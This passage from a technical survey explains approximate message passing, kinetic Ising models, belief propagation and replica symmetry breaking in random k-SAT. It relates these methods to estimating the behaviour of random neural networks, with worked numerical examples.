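The second term is the reaction term. Without it, the entries of x^t would contain leftovers of earlier signals. With it, they behave in a large network like Gaussian noise whose variance τ_t² follows a simple rule, called *state evolution*:

τ_(t+1)² = E[f(τ_t Z)²], where Z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

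State evolution is the same rule that would apply if approximate message passing (AMP) used a fresh matrix at every step. Bayati and Montanari proved in 2011 that it is exact for large Gaussian matrices and any fixed number of steps. If the function f leaves its input unchanged, AMP becomes x^(t+1) = Wx^t − x^(t−1), and the mean square stays at 1. Multiplying repeatedly by W without the subtracted term gives mean squares of 2, 5 and 14 after two, three and four steps.

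A real recurrent network does not subtract the returning signal, so an estimate of its behaviour has to include it. AMP helps by separating that signal out. Multiplying by a symmetric W twice without the subtraction gives the second AMP signal plus the original input. These are uncorrelated, so the variance is 1 + 1 = 2. Multiplying three times gives the third AMP signal plus twice the first, and the variance is 1 + 4 = 5.

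State evolution fails for some matrices whose entries look equally random. Suppose W is symmetric and orthogonal, with a random orientation and equal numbers of eigenvalues +1 and −1. Its entries again have a variance of about 1/n, but multiplying a signal by W twice returns the original signal. The second AMP step therefore gives W²x − x = 0, although state evolution predicts a variance of 1. AMP can also diverge if the entries have a non-zero mean or if the matrix stretches some directions much more than others. Gabrié reviews extensions for matrices whose entries are not independent, including vector AMP, which adapts its correction to how much the matrix stretches different directions.

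### Symmetric and asymmetric weights in kinetic Ising models

The closest physics analogue of passing activity through fixed weights is the *kinetic Ising model*. Its N spins update simultaneously, and spin i has mean tanh(H_i + Σ_j J_ij s_j(t−1)) given the previous state. Each time step works like a layer of noisy units, with the same weights in every layer. J_ij and J_ji can differ, unlike in a magnet at equilibrium.

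Mézard and Sakellariou (2011), in *Exact mean field inference in asymmetric kinetic Ising systems*, solved the fully asymmetric case, where J_ij and J_ji are independent. Each spin's input is a sum of many nearly independent terms, so Mézard and Sakellariou treat the input as Gaussian and average the tanh over that distribution. This gives the exact means in a large network, even when the weights are strong. Carrying a mean and a variance through a feedforward network uses the same idea.

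These dynamics also have naive and TAP equations. The naive equation applies the tanh to the mean input. The TAP equation subtracts m_i Σ_j J_ij²(1 − m_j²) inside the tanh. This correction looks like the reaction term, but here it accounts for the spread of the input and not for any returning influence, since expanding the Gaussian average for weak weights gives the same correction. If H_i = 1, the other spins average 0, and the squares of the weights into spin i sum to 1, the naive estimate of the spin's mean is 0.76, the TAP estimate is 0.48, and the Gaussian average is 0.55.

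The returning influence is a separate term, which Bachschmid-Romano, Battistin and colleagues (2016) derived in *Variational perturbation and extended Plefka approaches to dynamics on random networks* by tracking how each spin correlates with its own past and responds to earlier disturbances. The term is proportional to Σ_j J_ij J_ji and to the spin's past deviations from its mean. The means need no such term, because the equations already update them with the actual weights. In a large network, the sum vanishes if J_ij and J_ji are independent, because the products have random signs, but not if the weights are symmetric, because every product is then a square.

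They compared the methods on 50 spins over 100 steps, using 50,000 simulated runs for reference values. For weak weights, every method except naive mean field did about equally well. For stronger weights, their extended method was the most accurate at every degree of symmetry except in one fully asymmetric case with a varying outside field, where the Gaussian method was slightly better. They also varied the number of spins from 25 to 200 to see which errors shrink in larger networks.

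| Method | What it includes | Where its error fell as N grew |
|---|---|---|
| Naive mean field | means only | nowhere |
| TAP | first correction for the spread of the input | symmetric, weak weights |
| Mézard and Sakellariou | full Gaussian spread | asymmetric weights |
| Bachschmid-Romano and colleagues | Gaussian spread and returning influence | every case tested |

With strong symmetric weights, then, making the network larger does not correct the errors of a method that ignores the returning influence. The extended method takes a lot of computation because it tracks every pair of time steps and estimates its averages by simulating 50,000 random histories for each spin. It never runs the network itself, but it would still fail ARC's rough test that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling.

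Asymmetric weights do not guarantee good estimates either. Aguilera, Moosavi and Shimazaki (2020), in *A unifying framework for mean-field theories of asymmetric kinetic Ising systems*, compared estimates for 512 spins over 128 steps with a million simulated runs. The weights were independent but slightly positive on average, and their strength ranged from 30% below to 30% above the point where the spins' shared fluctuations are largest.

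At the critical point, every method predicted the average activity well, but only a new method that models each pair of spins jointly predicted the correlations closely. The TAP method greatly underestimated the correlations, and the Gaussian method moderately underestimated them. Both calculate the correlations at each step by treating the spins as independent one step earlier. A third method, which carries all the covariances forward much as covariance propagation does, overestimated the correlations. The new method had the lowest errors at almost every strength, and all the errors were smaller away from the critical point.

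The positive average is a more likely cause of these failures than returning influence. It gives the covariances the same sign, so they add up as they pass from step to step. Returning influence probably contributes little, since it is negligible for independent weights this small.

Repeating the prediction step also matters. When Aguilera and colleagues used the same methods to infer the weights from data, which requires predicting only one step at a time, three of the four did equally well and TAP did clearly worse. The kinetic Ising model may even be an easy test, because it adds new noise at every step, which weakens old correlations. ARC's networks, by contrast, have random inputs but no internal noise.

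### The gradient independence assumption

Even an ordinary feedforward network uses its weights twice during training. Backpropagation, which calculates how the output depends on each weight, sends a signal back through the transposes of the same matrices. Theorists often treat these transposes as fresh random matrices, which is called the *gradient independence assumption*. Greg Yang's *Tensor Programs*, a series of papers on very wide networks, proves that this assumption gives the right infinite-width results if the output layer's weights have mean 0, are independent of all the other weights, and appear nowhere else in the network.

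A single layer shows why this works. Let h = Wx as before, and let the output be ½ Σ_i v_i h_i², where the v_i are output weights. The gradient with respect to x is Wᵀu, where u_i = v_i h_i. By the formula for Wᵀu, the gradient includes a term equal to roughly x times the average of v_i h_i². If the v_i are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, this average is close to 0, so Wᵀ behaves as if it were independent of W.

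If every v_i is 1, the average is close to 1 and the assumption fails. The gradient is then WᵀWx, which has a mean square of 2 and contains a full copy of x. Treating Wᵀ as independent of W gives a mean square of 1 and no correlation with x. Making the network wider does not remove this error. A network that averages its last layer instead of weighting it randomly can therefore violate the assumption.

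The condition covers only the gradient at the start of training. The first training step changes W by a multiple of u xᵀ, so after it the weights depend on the signals.

### Random recurrent networks

In a wide recurrent network with independent random weights, a Gaussian description remains correct to first order over a fixed number of steps, provided that the network never uses the transpose of its weight matrix. But matching the accuracy of sampling requires much smaller errors, and the theorems of Wu and colleagues on higher cumulants assume that every layer has its own independent weights. A long sequence also makes the network very deep, which is difficult for cumulant propagation even with independent weights in each layer.

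In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that it expected random recurrent networks to be "much more difficult" than feedforward ones because of the shared weights. Its reason has more to do with structure than with correlations. Recurrent networks are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation given suitable weights, and ARC thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise in them by chance. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a mechanism needs the same operation at each of 20 steps, and a random matrix performs that operation with probability 1 in 1,000. A recurrent network reuses one matrix at every step, so the probability of getting the mechanism is also 1 in 1,000, whereas a feedforward network needs 20 independently drawn matrices that all perform the operation, which has probability 10⁻⁶⁰.

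ARC also thinks that solving this case could be major progress towards the full matching sampling principle. One idea is to use a compressed description of a network's weights as the advice. If every structure that causes an estimator to make errors also makes the weights compressible, an estimator that works on incompressible weights would be enough. Most random weights are incompressible, so a method for random recurrent networks might also work on the compressed description of any other program.

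By May 2026, the Alignment Research Center no longer thought this idea worked quite as stated. A network might first compute a one-way function of its own weights (one that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse). The useful structure could then be in the function's output, and a compressed description of the weights might not reveal it.

ARC's published results since then cover random feedforward networks. For future work, Wu and colleagues suggest studying the average behaviour of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all apply the same rule at every step. They do not list recurrent networks by name.

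ARC has also begun to study very small trained networks, some of them recurrent. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger models, including one with only 432 parameters, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate matched random sampling.

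## Correlations that reach across the network

Long loops in a large random graph make BP inaccurate only if correlation survives all the way around them. *Statistical physics and approximate message passing algorithms for sparse linear estimation problems* (Barbier, 2015) gives their typical length as proportional to log N for N variables. Suppose N is a million, each variable leads to three new ones, and each step along a path halves the correlation. A typical loop then has about 13 steps, and the correlation around it is about 0.0002. If each step instead keeps 90% of the correlation, about 0.27 survives, so the loop's length does little to prevent errors in BP.

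### How much correlation BP can tolerate

Most proven results about this concern random k-SAT, a standard test problem in computer science. It has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause lists k variables with a value for each, and a setting of the variables satisfies the clause if at least one of them has its listed value. In the random version, the variables and values in each clause are chosen at random. Z is the number of settings that satisfy every clause, and the difficulty depends on α, the ratio of clauses to variables.

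Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues, in *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems*, define correlation decay in three ways. The strictest is *uniqueness*: the probabilities for a variable hardly change, whatever values one gives to all the variables far away from it. *Non-reconstruction* asks for this only when the distant values are typical ones, drawn from the distribution itself. The weakest condition looks at only a few randomly chosen variables at a time. For two variables it says that

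E|P(x₁ and x₂ both true) − P(x₁ true) P(x₂ true)| → 0 as n grows,

where E averages over random formulas. This is the replica symmetric condition. Two random variables are usually about log n steps apart, so it rules out long-range correlation between typical pairs, but it allows a variable to depend on many distant ones taken together.

The differences between the conditions are large. In *The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited*, Chatterjee, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues (2025) prove bounds on where uniqueness ends. The other values in the table, for k = 4, are physicists' calculations.

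| Condition | Holds up to α of |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness | somewhere between 0.31 and 1.54 |
| Non-reconstruction | 9.38 |
| Replica symmetric | 9.55 |
| Solutions exist | 9.93 |

Krzakala and colleagues report that in practice BP works up to about the point where the weakest condition fails. A test based on uniqueness would therefore reject BP over most of the range where it is accurate.

### The k-SAT theorem of 2020

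Coja-Oghlan, Müller and Ravelomanana (2020), in *Belief Propagation on the random k-SAT model*, proved that the replica symmetric condition is enough for BP to estimate Z. They study a softer version of the problem, in which a setting may break clauses but each broken clause multiplies the setting's weight by e^(−β), with β at least 1. The theorem requires k to be larger than a constant they do not calculate, and α to be at most 2ᵏ ln 2 − 10k. This covers nearly the whole range in which solutions exist, which ends at about α = 2ᵏ ln 2 − 0.85.

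When belief propagation starts with every message at 1/2 and runs for t rounds, it gives a Bethe estimate B_t of ln Z. If the replica symmetric condition holds, the average of |B_t − ln Z|/n goes to zero as first n and then t goes to infinity.

A condition on pairs is enough, even though BP needs all k variables of a deleted clause to be independent together. This is partly because the clause's variables were chosen at random, so once it is gone they are k typical variables, usually far apart. There is also a lemma that if most pairs in a large collection are nearly independent, so are most groups of any fixed size.

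In a small collection, variables can be dependent even when every pair is independent. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let x₃ = x₁x₂. Every pair is independent, but the three together are not. Adding a fourth variable x₄ = x₁x₂ creates a dependent pair, because x₄ always equals x₃. More generally, if x₁x₂ has correlation c with each of many other variables, those variables must have an average correlation of at least about c² with one another. So if most triples in a large collection are dependent, the dependence must also show up in pairs.

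BP's equations may have more than one solution, so the proof also has to show that BP finds the right one. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues prove that nearly all the true marginals are close to 1/2, and that, on a random tree, the effect of BP's starting messages fades if most of them are close to 1/2.

The theorem depends on a condition that, in 2020, had been proved only for α of the order of (ln k)/k. Chen, Lonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Counting random k-SAT near the satisfiability threshold*, extended this range to 2ᵏ/kᶜ for some constant c, but for the strict version of the problem, in which no clause may be broken. Also for the strict version, Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the replica symmetric formula gives the right count for every k ≥ 3, as long as uniqueness holds. For k = 3, this covers α up to at least 0.45, while physicists expect solutions to exist up to 4.27.

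The accuracy is also far too low for estimating small probabilities with BP. An error of 0.001 per variable is small in the theorem's terms, but with a million variables it changes Z by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰.

### When paths multiply faster than correlation fades

The number of paths leaving a variable grows with distance, while the effect along each path shrinks. In a random graph of spins where each spin leads to c new ones, the correlation across one link is t = tanh(βJ), as in the ring of magnets. When the messages are nearly uniform, a small change in one message changes the next by t times as much. After ℓ steps, about cˡ such changes arrive at a spin, each multiplied by tˡ.

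If the changes have random signs, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only as the square root of their number. Its typical size is (√c · |t|)ˡ, so small changes die out if

c t² < 1

and grow if c t² > 1. In the second case BP's uniform solution is unstable. *The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection* (2017) derives this condition for the problem of finding hidden groups in a network from its links, and *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (2026) proves the growth factor per round for the same problem. For constraints on k variables each, *Biased measures for random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2020) gives a condition of the same form, with (k − 1) times the number of further constraints per variable in place of c.

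The same sum gives the correlation between two random spins. In a graph of N spins, about cˡ/N paths of length ℓ connect them. With random signs, the squared contributions of these paths add up to (c t²)ˡ/N. Below the threshold, the total over all lengths is about a constant divided by N, so the replica symmetric condition holds. At the threshold, the constant becomes infinite.

If all the links are positive, the changes add up without cancelling, and the limit is c t = 1. With c = 3, this means t = 0.33 instead of 0.58. Above this limit, the spins mostly point the same way, either up or down. Two spins at opposite ends of the graph then tend to agree because both follow the overall direction. Barbier notes that BP has one solution for each direction.

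One can test for this warning sign by changing the messages slightly and seeing whether the change grows. According to Wemmenhove and Kappen, BP often stops converging at low temperatures, and for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model this kind of test locates the point where the replica symmetric solution becomes unstable. The test can miss problems because it examines only the neighbourhood of one solution. *Notes on computational-to-statistical gaps* (2018) points out that, with four or more hidden groups, the links in some networks contain enough information to detect the groups even though BP's uniform solution is still stable.

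For a forward estimate, the test gives no warning at all, because a single forward pass always converges.

### One hidden gate

Units across a network can also tend to switch on and off together. Suppose 100 units depend on a hidden gate that is on half the time. Each unit is on with probability 0.9 when the gate is on and 0.1 when it is off, and the units are otherwise independent. Every unit is on half the time overall, so a forward pass that tracks only marginal probabilities treats them as 100 independent fair coins.

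The average number of units that are on is 50 with or without the gate. But all 100 are on with probability

½ × 0.9¹⁰⁰ + ½ × 0.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵,

whereas independence gives 0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹. The variance of the number is also wrong. Once we know the state of the gate, the variance is 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9. The gate also moves the mean between 10 and 90, which adds 40² = 1,600. The total is 1,609, while independence gives 25.

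| | True value | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number on | 50 | 50 |
| Variance | 1,609 | 25 |
| Probability that all are on | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

Any two units are both on with probability 0.41, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. This gap of 0.16 stays the same however many units there are, so the replica symmetric condition fails.

Conditioning on the gate corrects all of these errors and requires only two cases, while tracking covariances corrects only the variance. A Gaussian with mean 50 and variance 1,609 puts about 11% of its probability above 99.5, so it overestimates the chance that all units are on by a factor of about 8,000. It also puts about a fifth of its probability between 40 and 60, where the true number of units that are on almost never falls.

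The gate can be many layers away from the units it controls. If each layer passes on the gate's value but flips it with probability 1%, the correlation is multiplied by 0.98 at each layer, and 67% of it remains after 20 layers. With a flip probability of 10%, only about 1% remains. An input shared many layers back is therefore harmless only if the layers in between do not preserve it, and training may favour preserving a useful signal.

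### Bottlenecks and weak shared signals

A narrow layer has a similar effect. Suppose ten independent numbers feed a layer of 1,000 units with random weights. Two units in the wide layer typically have a correlation of about 1/√10, or 0.32. This correlation depends on the width of the narrow layer, so widening the next layer doesn't change it. A network that sends each input to one of several blocks also creates a gate, since the choice of block affects every unit in it.

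Even a weak gate matters when a unit adds up many others. If 10,000 units are each on with probability 0.55 or 0.45, depending on a shared gate, the correlation between any two is only 0.01. Assuming independence gives the number of active units a variance of 2,500, but the true variance is about 252,000.

This limits how far the k-SAT theorem carries over to neural networks. A clause contains k variables, and k stays fixed as the problem grows, whereas a unit in a fully connected layer takes input from all n units in the previous layer. If every pair of those n units has a correlation of 1/√n, the replica symmetric condition holds, because the correlation vanishes as n grows. But the variance of their sum is about √n times what independence predicts, because the covariances do not cancel as they do in wide random networks. Small pairwise correlations are therefore not enough to justify assuming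 independence in a trained network, where many units may respond to the same feature and a later unit may add their outputs with weights of the same sign.

### Depth, and the boundary between order and chaos

Deep networks can develop shared directions without any gate or bottleneck. The theory of *signal propagation* in wide random networks helps to explain this. It asks what happens to a small change in the input as it passes through the layers. Let the weights have variance σ²/n. Each layer then multiplies the mean squared size of the change by

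χ = σ² E[φ′(z)²],

where φ′ is the slope of the nonlinear operation and z is a unit's input. This has the same form as c t². Each unit passes the change on to n others, and the average squared effect on each is χ/n.

If χ is below 1, changes die out and all inputs end up with nearly the same activity, which physicists call order. If χ is above 1, nearby inputs separate, which they call chaos. For ReLU the slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so with σ² = 2 we get χ = 1. The random ReLU networks of Wu and colleagues are exactly on the boundary, where small changes neither die out nor grow on average, so a signal can cross many layers.

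As different inputs pass through a very wide ReLU network, their activations slowly become more alike. The similarity between two inputs at a given layer can be measured by the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors. For two independent random inputs, this cosine starts at 0, and a standard formula gives its value after each layer.

| ReLU layers | Cosine between two inputs' activity | Share of the mean square that varies with the input | Units of the next layer that are on for just one of the two inputs |
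|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 68% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.83 | 17% | 19% |
| 32 | 0.97 | 3% | 7% |

The table compares two inputs across all the neurons of a layer, whereas the presumption of independence concerns two neurons across all inputs. High similarity in the table therefore does not show that neurons are correlated. If every neuron had a large constant value plus a little noise of its own, any two inputs would give almost identical activity, yet the neurons would be independent.

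After 32 layers, most units are either on for nearly all inputs or off for nearly all, and a ReLU that never switches is linear. The part of the signal that varies with the input therefore passes through something close to a long product of random matrices. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences build up over many layers.

For a purely linear network one can calculate how far this goes. Let λ₁, …, λ_n be the variances of a layer's activity along its principal directions, and define the effective number of directions as (Σλ)²/Σλ². It is n if all the variances are equal and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. For L layers of independent Gaussian weights, a standard result on random matrices gives about

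n/(L + 1).

This is about 8 directions in a network 256 wide and 32 deep, and about 60 in one 1,024 wide and 16 deep. The mean squared correlation between two neurons is about L/n, so a typical correlation is 0.35 in the first network and 0.125 in the second. The two main phases of ARC's contest use networks of these shapes. The error that Wu and colleagues conjecture for cumulant propagation also depends on L/n.

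A nonlinear operation that bends the signal slows this process. To leading order, the operation multiplies the existing mean squared correlation by r², where r is the fraction of a small correlation that survives, and the next layer of random weights then adds 1/n. In a linear network r is 1, and the total grows to L/n after L layers. For a ReLU whose input has mean 0, r is 0.25/0.341, or 0.73. If r stayed at that value, the mean squared correlation would settle at about 2.2/n at any depth. But in deep ReLU networks the units that are still active switch on and off less and less, so r approaches 1 and correlation starts to accumulate. In a chaotic network the nonlinear operation keeps bending the signal strongly, so r can stay well below 1. So the conditions that let information about the input survive to a great depth also make the neurons more dependent.

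Suppose a unit in the next layer has fresh random weights, and we calculate its variance from the linear result while ignoring the covariances between its inputs. The typical relative error is about √(2L/n), which is 50% for the network 256 wide and 32 deep. Having few directions also makes the sum of 256 terms behave more like a sum of eight, which undermines the usual reason for treating the unit's input as Gaussian.

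The best way to account for a shared signal depends on how many directions it has and how they are distributed. For a gate, conditioning on its two cases is enough, but using covariances is not. With eight continuous directions, conditioning is impractical because trying ten values of each would require 10⁸ cases, but one covariance matrix fully describes their dependence if they are jointly Gaussian. If a network has many shared directions that are far from Gaussian, neither method is enough on its own.

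## Replica symmetry breaking: when the distribution splits into clusters

A hidden gate splits a distribution into two clusters, and conditioning on the gate lets us treat each one separately. In heavily constrained problems, the distribution can instead split into a number of clusters that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and we have no list of them to condition on. Physicists can often still estimate Z from the statistics of the clusters, without identifying each one.

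### The overlap between two samples

One can detect clusters without labels by drawing two independent samples, s and s′, from the same distribution. If each of the N variables is +1 or −1, the *overlap* of the samples is

q = (1/N) Σ_i s_i s′_i.

The overlap between two samples is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In the example of 100 units behind a gate, let +1 mean on and −1 mean off. Each unit has mean 0.8 when the gate is on and −0.8 when it is off. Two samples with the same gate state have an overlap of about 0.64, and samples with different gate states have about −0.64. Independent fair coins would give an overlap near 0.

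The overlap is closely related to the dependence between pairs of variables. Multiplying out q² gives

Var(q) = (1/N²) Σ_{i,j} (E[s_i s_j]² − E[s_i]² E[s_j]²).

If most pairs of units are nearly independent, most terms are close to 0 and the overlap is almost the same for any two samples, which is the replica symmetric case. With the gate, every pair of units contributes 0.64² = 0.41, so the overlap still varies from one pair of samples to another, however many units there are.

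The name comes from a trick for calculating the quenched average:

E[ln Z] = lim (E[Zⁿ] − 1)/n as n → 0.

For a whole number n, Zⁿ is the total weight of n copies, or *replicas*, of the system with the same interactions. The replicas are interchangeable, so the simplest assumption is that every pair has the same overlap. This is wrong if some pairs are in the same cluster and others are not. Giorgio Parisi worked out around 1980 how to let the overlaps differ. Braunstein and Semerjian call the step to n = 0 "a questionable mathematical construction", but mathematicians have proved its predictions for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model.

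### Counting clusters by size

*One-step RSB* (1RSB) assumes that the distribution splits into clusters and that the simple cavity method works inside each one. Z is then the sum of the cluster weights. About e^(NΣ(f)) clusters have weight e^(Nf), where Σ(f) is called the *complexity*. Together, these clusters contribute e^(N[Σ(f) + f]) to Z, so for large N the value of f with the largest Σ(f) + f dominates the sum. Only values with Σ(f) ≥ 0 are allowed, because a negative Σ(f) gives a number of clusters far below 1, which means that there are none.

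As a toy case, let Σ(f) = S − 5(f − 0.2)², where S falls as one adds constraints, and let N = 1,000.

| Weight of one cluster | Clusters if S = 0.09 | Their total weight | Clusters if S = 0.0125 | Their total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^200 | e^90 | e^290 | e^12.5 | e^212.5 |
| e^250 | e^77.5 | e^327.5 | about 1 | e^250 |
| e^300 | e^40 | e^340 | e^(−37.5), so none | 0 |

When S = 0.09, about e^40 (2 × 10¹⁷) clusters hold nearly all the weight, and neither the most common clusters nor the largest ones contribute much. When S = 0.0125, Σ is negative at f = 0.3, so no clusters with that f exist. Z is then about e^250 and comes from the few largest clusters. Maximising Σ(f) + f without checking the sign of Σ would still select f = 0.3 and give Z = e^262.5, which is about 270,000 times too large.

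To handle both cases, physicists raise each cluster's weight to a power m, called the Parisi parameter:

Σ_γ Z_γ^m ≈ e^(Nφ(m)), where φ(m) = max over f of [Σ(f) + mf].

Here γ runs over the clusters and Z_γ is the weight of cluster γ. The slope of Σ at the maximum is −m. With m = 0 every cluster counts equally, so the sum is the number of clusters, and with m = 1 it is the unchecked estimate of Z. The 1RSB estimate of (ln Z)/N is the smallest value of φ(m)/m for m between 0 and 1. In the toy case φ(m)/m = S/m + 0.2 + m/20, and the estimate is correct for both values of S. It is 0.34 for S = 0.09, at m = 1, and 0.25 for S = 0.0125, at m = 0.5.

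*Clusters of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in random k-satisfiability* (Montanari, Ricci-Tersenghi and Semerjian, 2008) explains that the value at m = 1 equals the replica symmetric estimate, which is the Bethe estimate averaged over random graphs. The Bethe estimate is therefore right in the toy case with e^40 important clusters and wrong in the toy case with a few. For a softened version of random k-SAT, theorems also guarantee that φ(m)/m is at least the true value for every m between 0 and 1.

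Independence assumptions still work when there are a huge number of clusters. Among e^40 clusters of equal weight, two samples almost never land in the same one, so their overlap is almost always the same and most pairs of variables remain nearly independent. When a few clusters hold most of the probability, two samples often share a cluster, so the overlap takes two values and distant variables are correlated. By a standard result, the probability that two samples share a cluster is 1 − m on average, or one half in the toy case with S = 0.0125.

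### Messages that become distributions

The ordinary BP equations hold inside each cluster, so every edge of the factor graph has a separate message for each cluster. There are too many messages to list, so the 1RSB method keeps a distribution over messages for each edge, with each cluster weighted in proportion to Z_γ^m.

An update combines one message from each incoming distribution using the ordinary BP equation. It gives the result a weight of zᵐ, where z is the total before rescaling, and averages over all combinations. Attaching a new variable multiplies the weight of each cluster by z, so the factor zᵐ counts every cluster in the right proportion.

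Suppose a variable receives two messages. Each message assigns probability 0.9 to the value 1 in half the clusters and 0.5 in the other half, independently of the other message.

| Incoming messages | Share of combinations | z | Outgoing message | Share after weighting, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 25% | 0.82 | 0.988 | 35% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 43% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22% |

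For m = 1, the average outgoing message is 0.845. Ordinary BP uses the average incoming message of 0.7 twice and gives the same value, 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. For m = 0, the average is 0.822. Krzakala and colleagues point out that the averages always satisfy the BP equations at m = 1, so BP can be accurate without tracking the clusters.

Once the distributions stop changing, a version of the Bethe formula with averages of zᵐ gives φ(m), and from it Σ. This calculation is much harder than BP. For a typical random graph, it requires tracking how the distributions vary from line to line, usually with a long list of lists of numbers. Montanari and colleagues found large simplifications only at m = 0 and m = 1.

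### Random k-SAT as constraints are added

Random k-SAT goes through both situations from the toy case as the ratio α of clauses to variables rises. For k = 4, non-reconstruction fails at the ratio where the clusters appear, and the replica symmetric condition fails at the ratio where a few clusters begin to contain most of the solutions. Montanari and colleagues calculated these thresholds with the cavity method.

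| k | Clustering | Condensation | No solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 9.547 | 9.931 |
| 5 | 19.16 | 20.80 | 21.117 |
| 6 | 36.53 | 43.08 | 43.37 |

For k = 4, small clusters exist from about α = 8.3, but they contain only an exponentially small share of the solutions. Almost all the other solutions form one large cluster. At α = 9.38 this cluster breaks into exponentially many, and solutions in different clusters differ in a fixed fraction of their variables. Programs that sample by changing a few variables at a time then take exponentially long to move between clusters. The number of solutions still changes smoothly as α passes 9.38, and the Bethe estimate remains correct, so BP can count the solutions correctly in a range of α where these programs cannot sample them.

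*Condensation* begins at 9.547, where Σ reaches zero for the clusters that dominate at m = 1. Above this threshold, most solutions are in a few large clusters, and the Bethe estimate of the number of solutions is too high. The 2020 theorem on BP and k-SAT no longer applies, because it requires the replica symmetric condition. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the rigorous interpolation method confirms that the replica symmetric count fails above this threshold. At 9.931, the largest value of Σ reaches zero and even the most numerous clusters disappear.

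The range where solutions exist but the Bethe estimate fails is narrow for large k. Krzakala and colleagues' formulas imply that its width approaches ln 2 − ½, or about 0.19 clauses per variable, while the satisfiability threshold grows like 2ᵏ ln 2.

The case k = 3 is different because clustering and condensation both occur at α = 3.86. From that point, correlations between distant variables rise gradually from zero, and small changes in the BP messages begin to grow. For k = 4, these correlations jump to a positive value at α = 9.38, but the BP solution stays stable until α is about 10.2, by which point the problem has no solutions. Testing the stability of the BP solution therefore does not detect condensation for k = 4.

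Mathematicians have proved most of this picture for large k, where Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun showed that the satisfiability threshold matches the cavity prediction. In 2026 OpenAI proved that a limiting threshold exists for every fixed k, as *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026) explains. *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (2026) shows that the threshold is no higher than the cavity prediction for every k. *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (2026) obtains the same bound by restricting a more general formula to one step of RSB.

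### Survey propagation

*Survey propagation* (SP) is the 1RSB method at m = 0, turned into an algorithm for single formulas. In *Survey propagation*, Braunstein, Mézard and Zecchina describe a version for k-SAT that needs only one number per line, η_a→i, which is the share of clusters in which clause a forces variable i to take a particular value. Clause a does this when other clauses force all its other variables to values that don't satisfy it.

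For each other variable j of clause a, SP uses the surveys from j's other clauses to calculate three probabilities: that at least one clause forces j against a and none forces it in favour of a, that the reverse happens, and that no clause forces j at all. It leaves out the contradictory case, where clauses force j both ways, and rescales these three to sum to 1. The new η_a→i is the product, over all these j, of the rescaled probability that j is forced against a.

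Suppose clause a has three variables and sends a survey to one of them. Each of the other two has one clause that forces it against a with η = 0.5 and one that forces it in favour with η = 0.2. The probability that a variable is forced only against a is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, only in favour is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and neither way is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. These sum to 0.9, so each variable is forced against a in 0.4/0.9 ≈ 44% of clusters, and the new survey is (0.4/0.9)² ≈ 0.20.

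SP works past condensation because it gives each cluster the same weight. In the toy case with S = 0.0125, a few clusters hold most of the solutions, but there are still e^12.5 clusters of the most common size. Two clusters picked at random are almost always different, so correlations are again weak enough for message passing to work.

To find a solution, Braunstein and colleagues run SP, fix the variable most strongly biased toward one value across clusters, simplify the formula and repeat. When all the surveys reach zero, an ordinary local search assigns the remaining variables. With k = 3, α = 4.24 and 100,000 variables, this method solved all 50 random formulas tested when each round fixed 0.125% of the remaining variables, but only 22% of them when each round fixed 4%.

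Marino, Parisi and Ricci-Tersenghi (2015) got further in *The Backtracking Survey Propagation Algorithm for Solving Random K-SAT Problems* by letting the algorithm release variables it had fixed earlier, an idea introduced in *A backtracking survey propagation algorithm for K-satisfiability*. They also estimated where each version of the algorithm stops working on very large formulas.

| | k = 3 | k = 4 |
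|---|---|---|
| SP, each variable fixed once | 4.2525 | 9.83 |
| SP with backtracking | close to 4.267 | about 9.9 |
| Solutions exist up to | 4.267 | 9.931 |

These limits are extrapolated from experiments in which the running time grew almost in proportion to the number of variables. All the solutions they found were in clusters without *frozen* variables, which have the same value in every solution of a cluster. They conjecture that no algorithm whose running time grows this way can find solutions once every cluster has frozen variables.

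BP can guide the same kind of search. Krzakala and colleagues tried this for k = 4, running 20 rounds of BP before fixing each variable. The search solved about 40% of formulas at α = 9.5, which is above the clustering threshold but below the condensation threshold, and failed at 9.7. But for very large formulas, Marino and colleagues report a limit of only 9.05. Each variable the search fixes changes the formula, so BP can fail partway through even if its first marginals were accurate.

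SP estimates the number of clusters, so it does not correct the Bethe estimate of Z. In the toy case, the number of clusters is e^12.5, while Z is e^250. Correcting Z requires the harder calculation at the right value of m, which is between 0 and 1.

### Clusters within clusters

In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model below the critical temperature (β > 1), each cluster contains smaller clusters, which contain smaller ones again, without end. This endless hierarchy, as opposed to a single division into clusters, is called *full RSB*. The overlap of two samples can take a continuous range of values, depending on how far down the hierarchy they share a cluster. For any three samples, the two smallest of the three overlaps are equal, just as, in a family tree, the two closest of three relatives have the same most recent common ancestor with the third.

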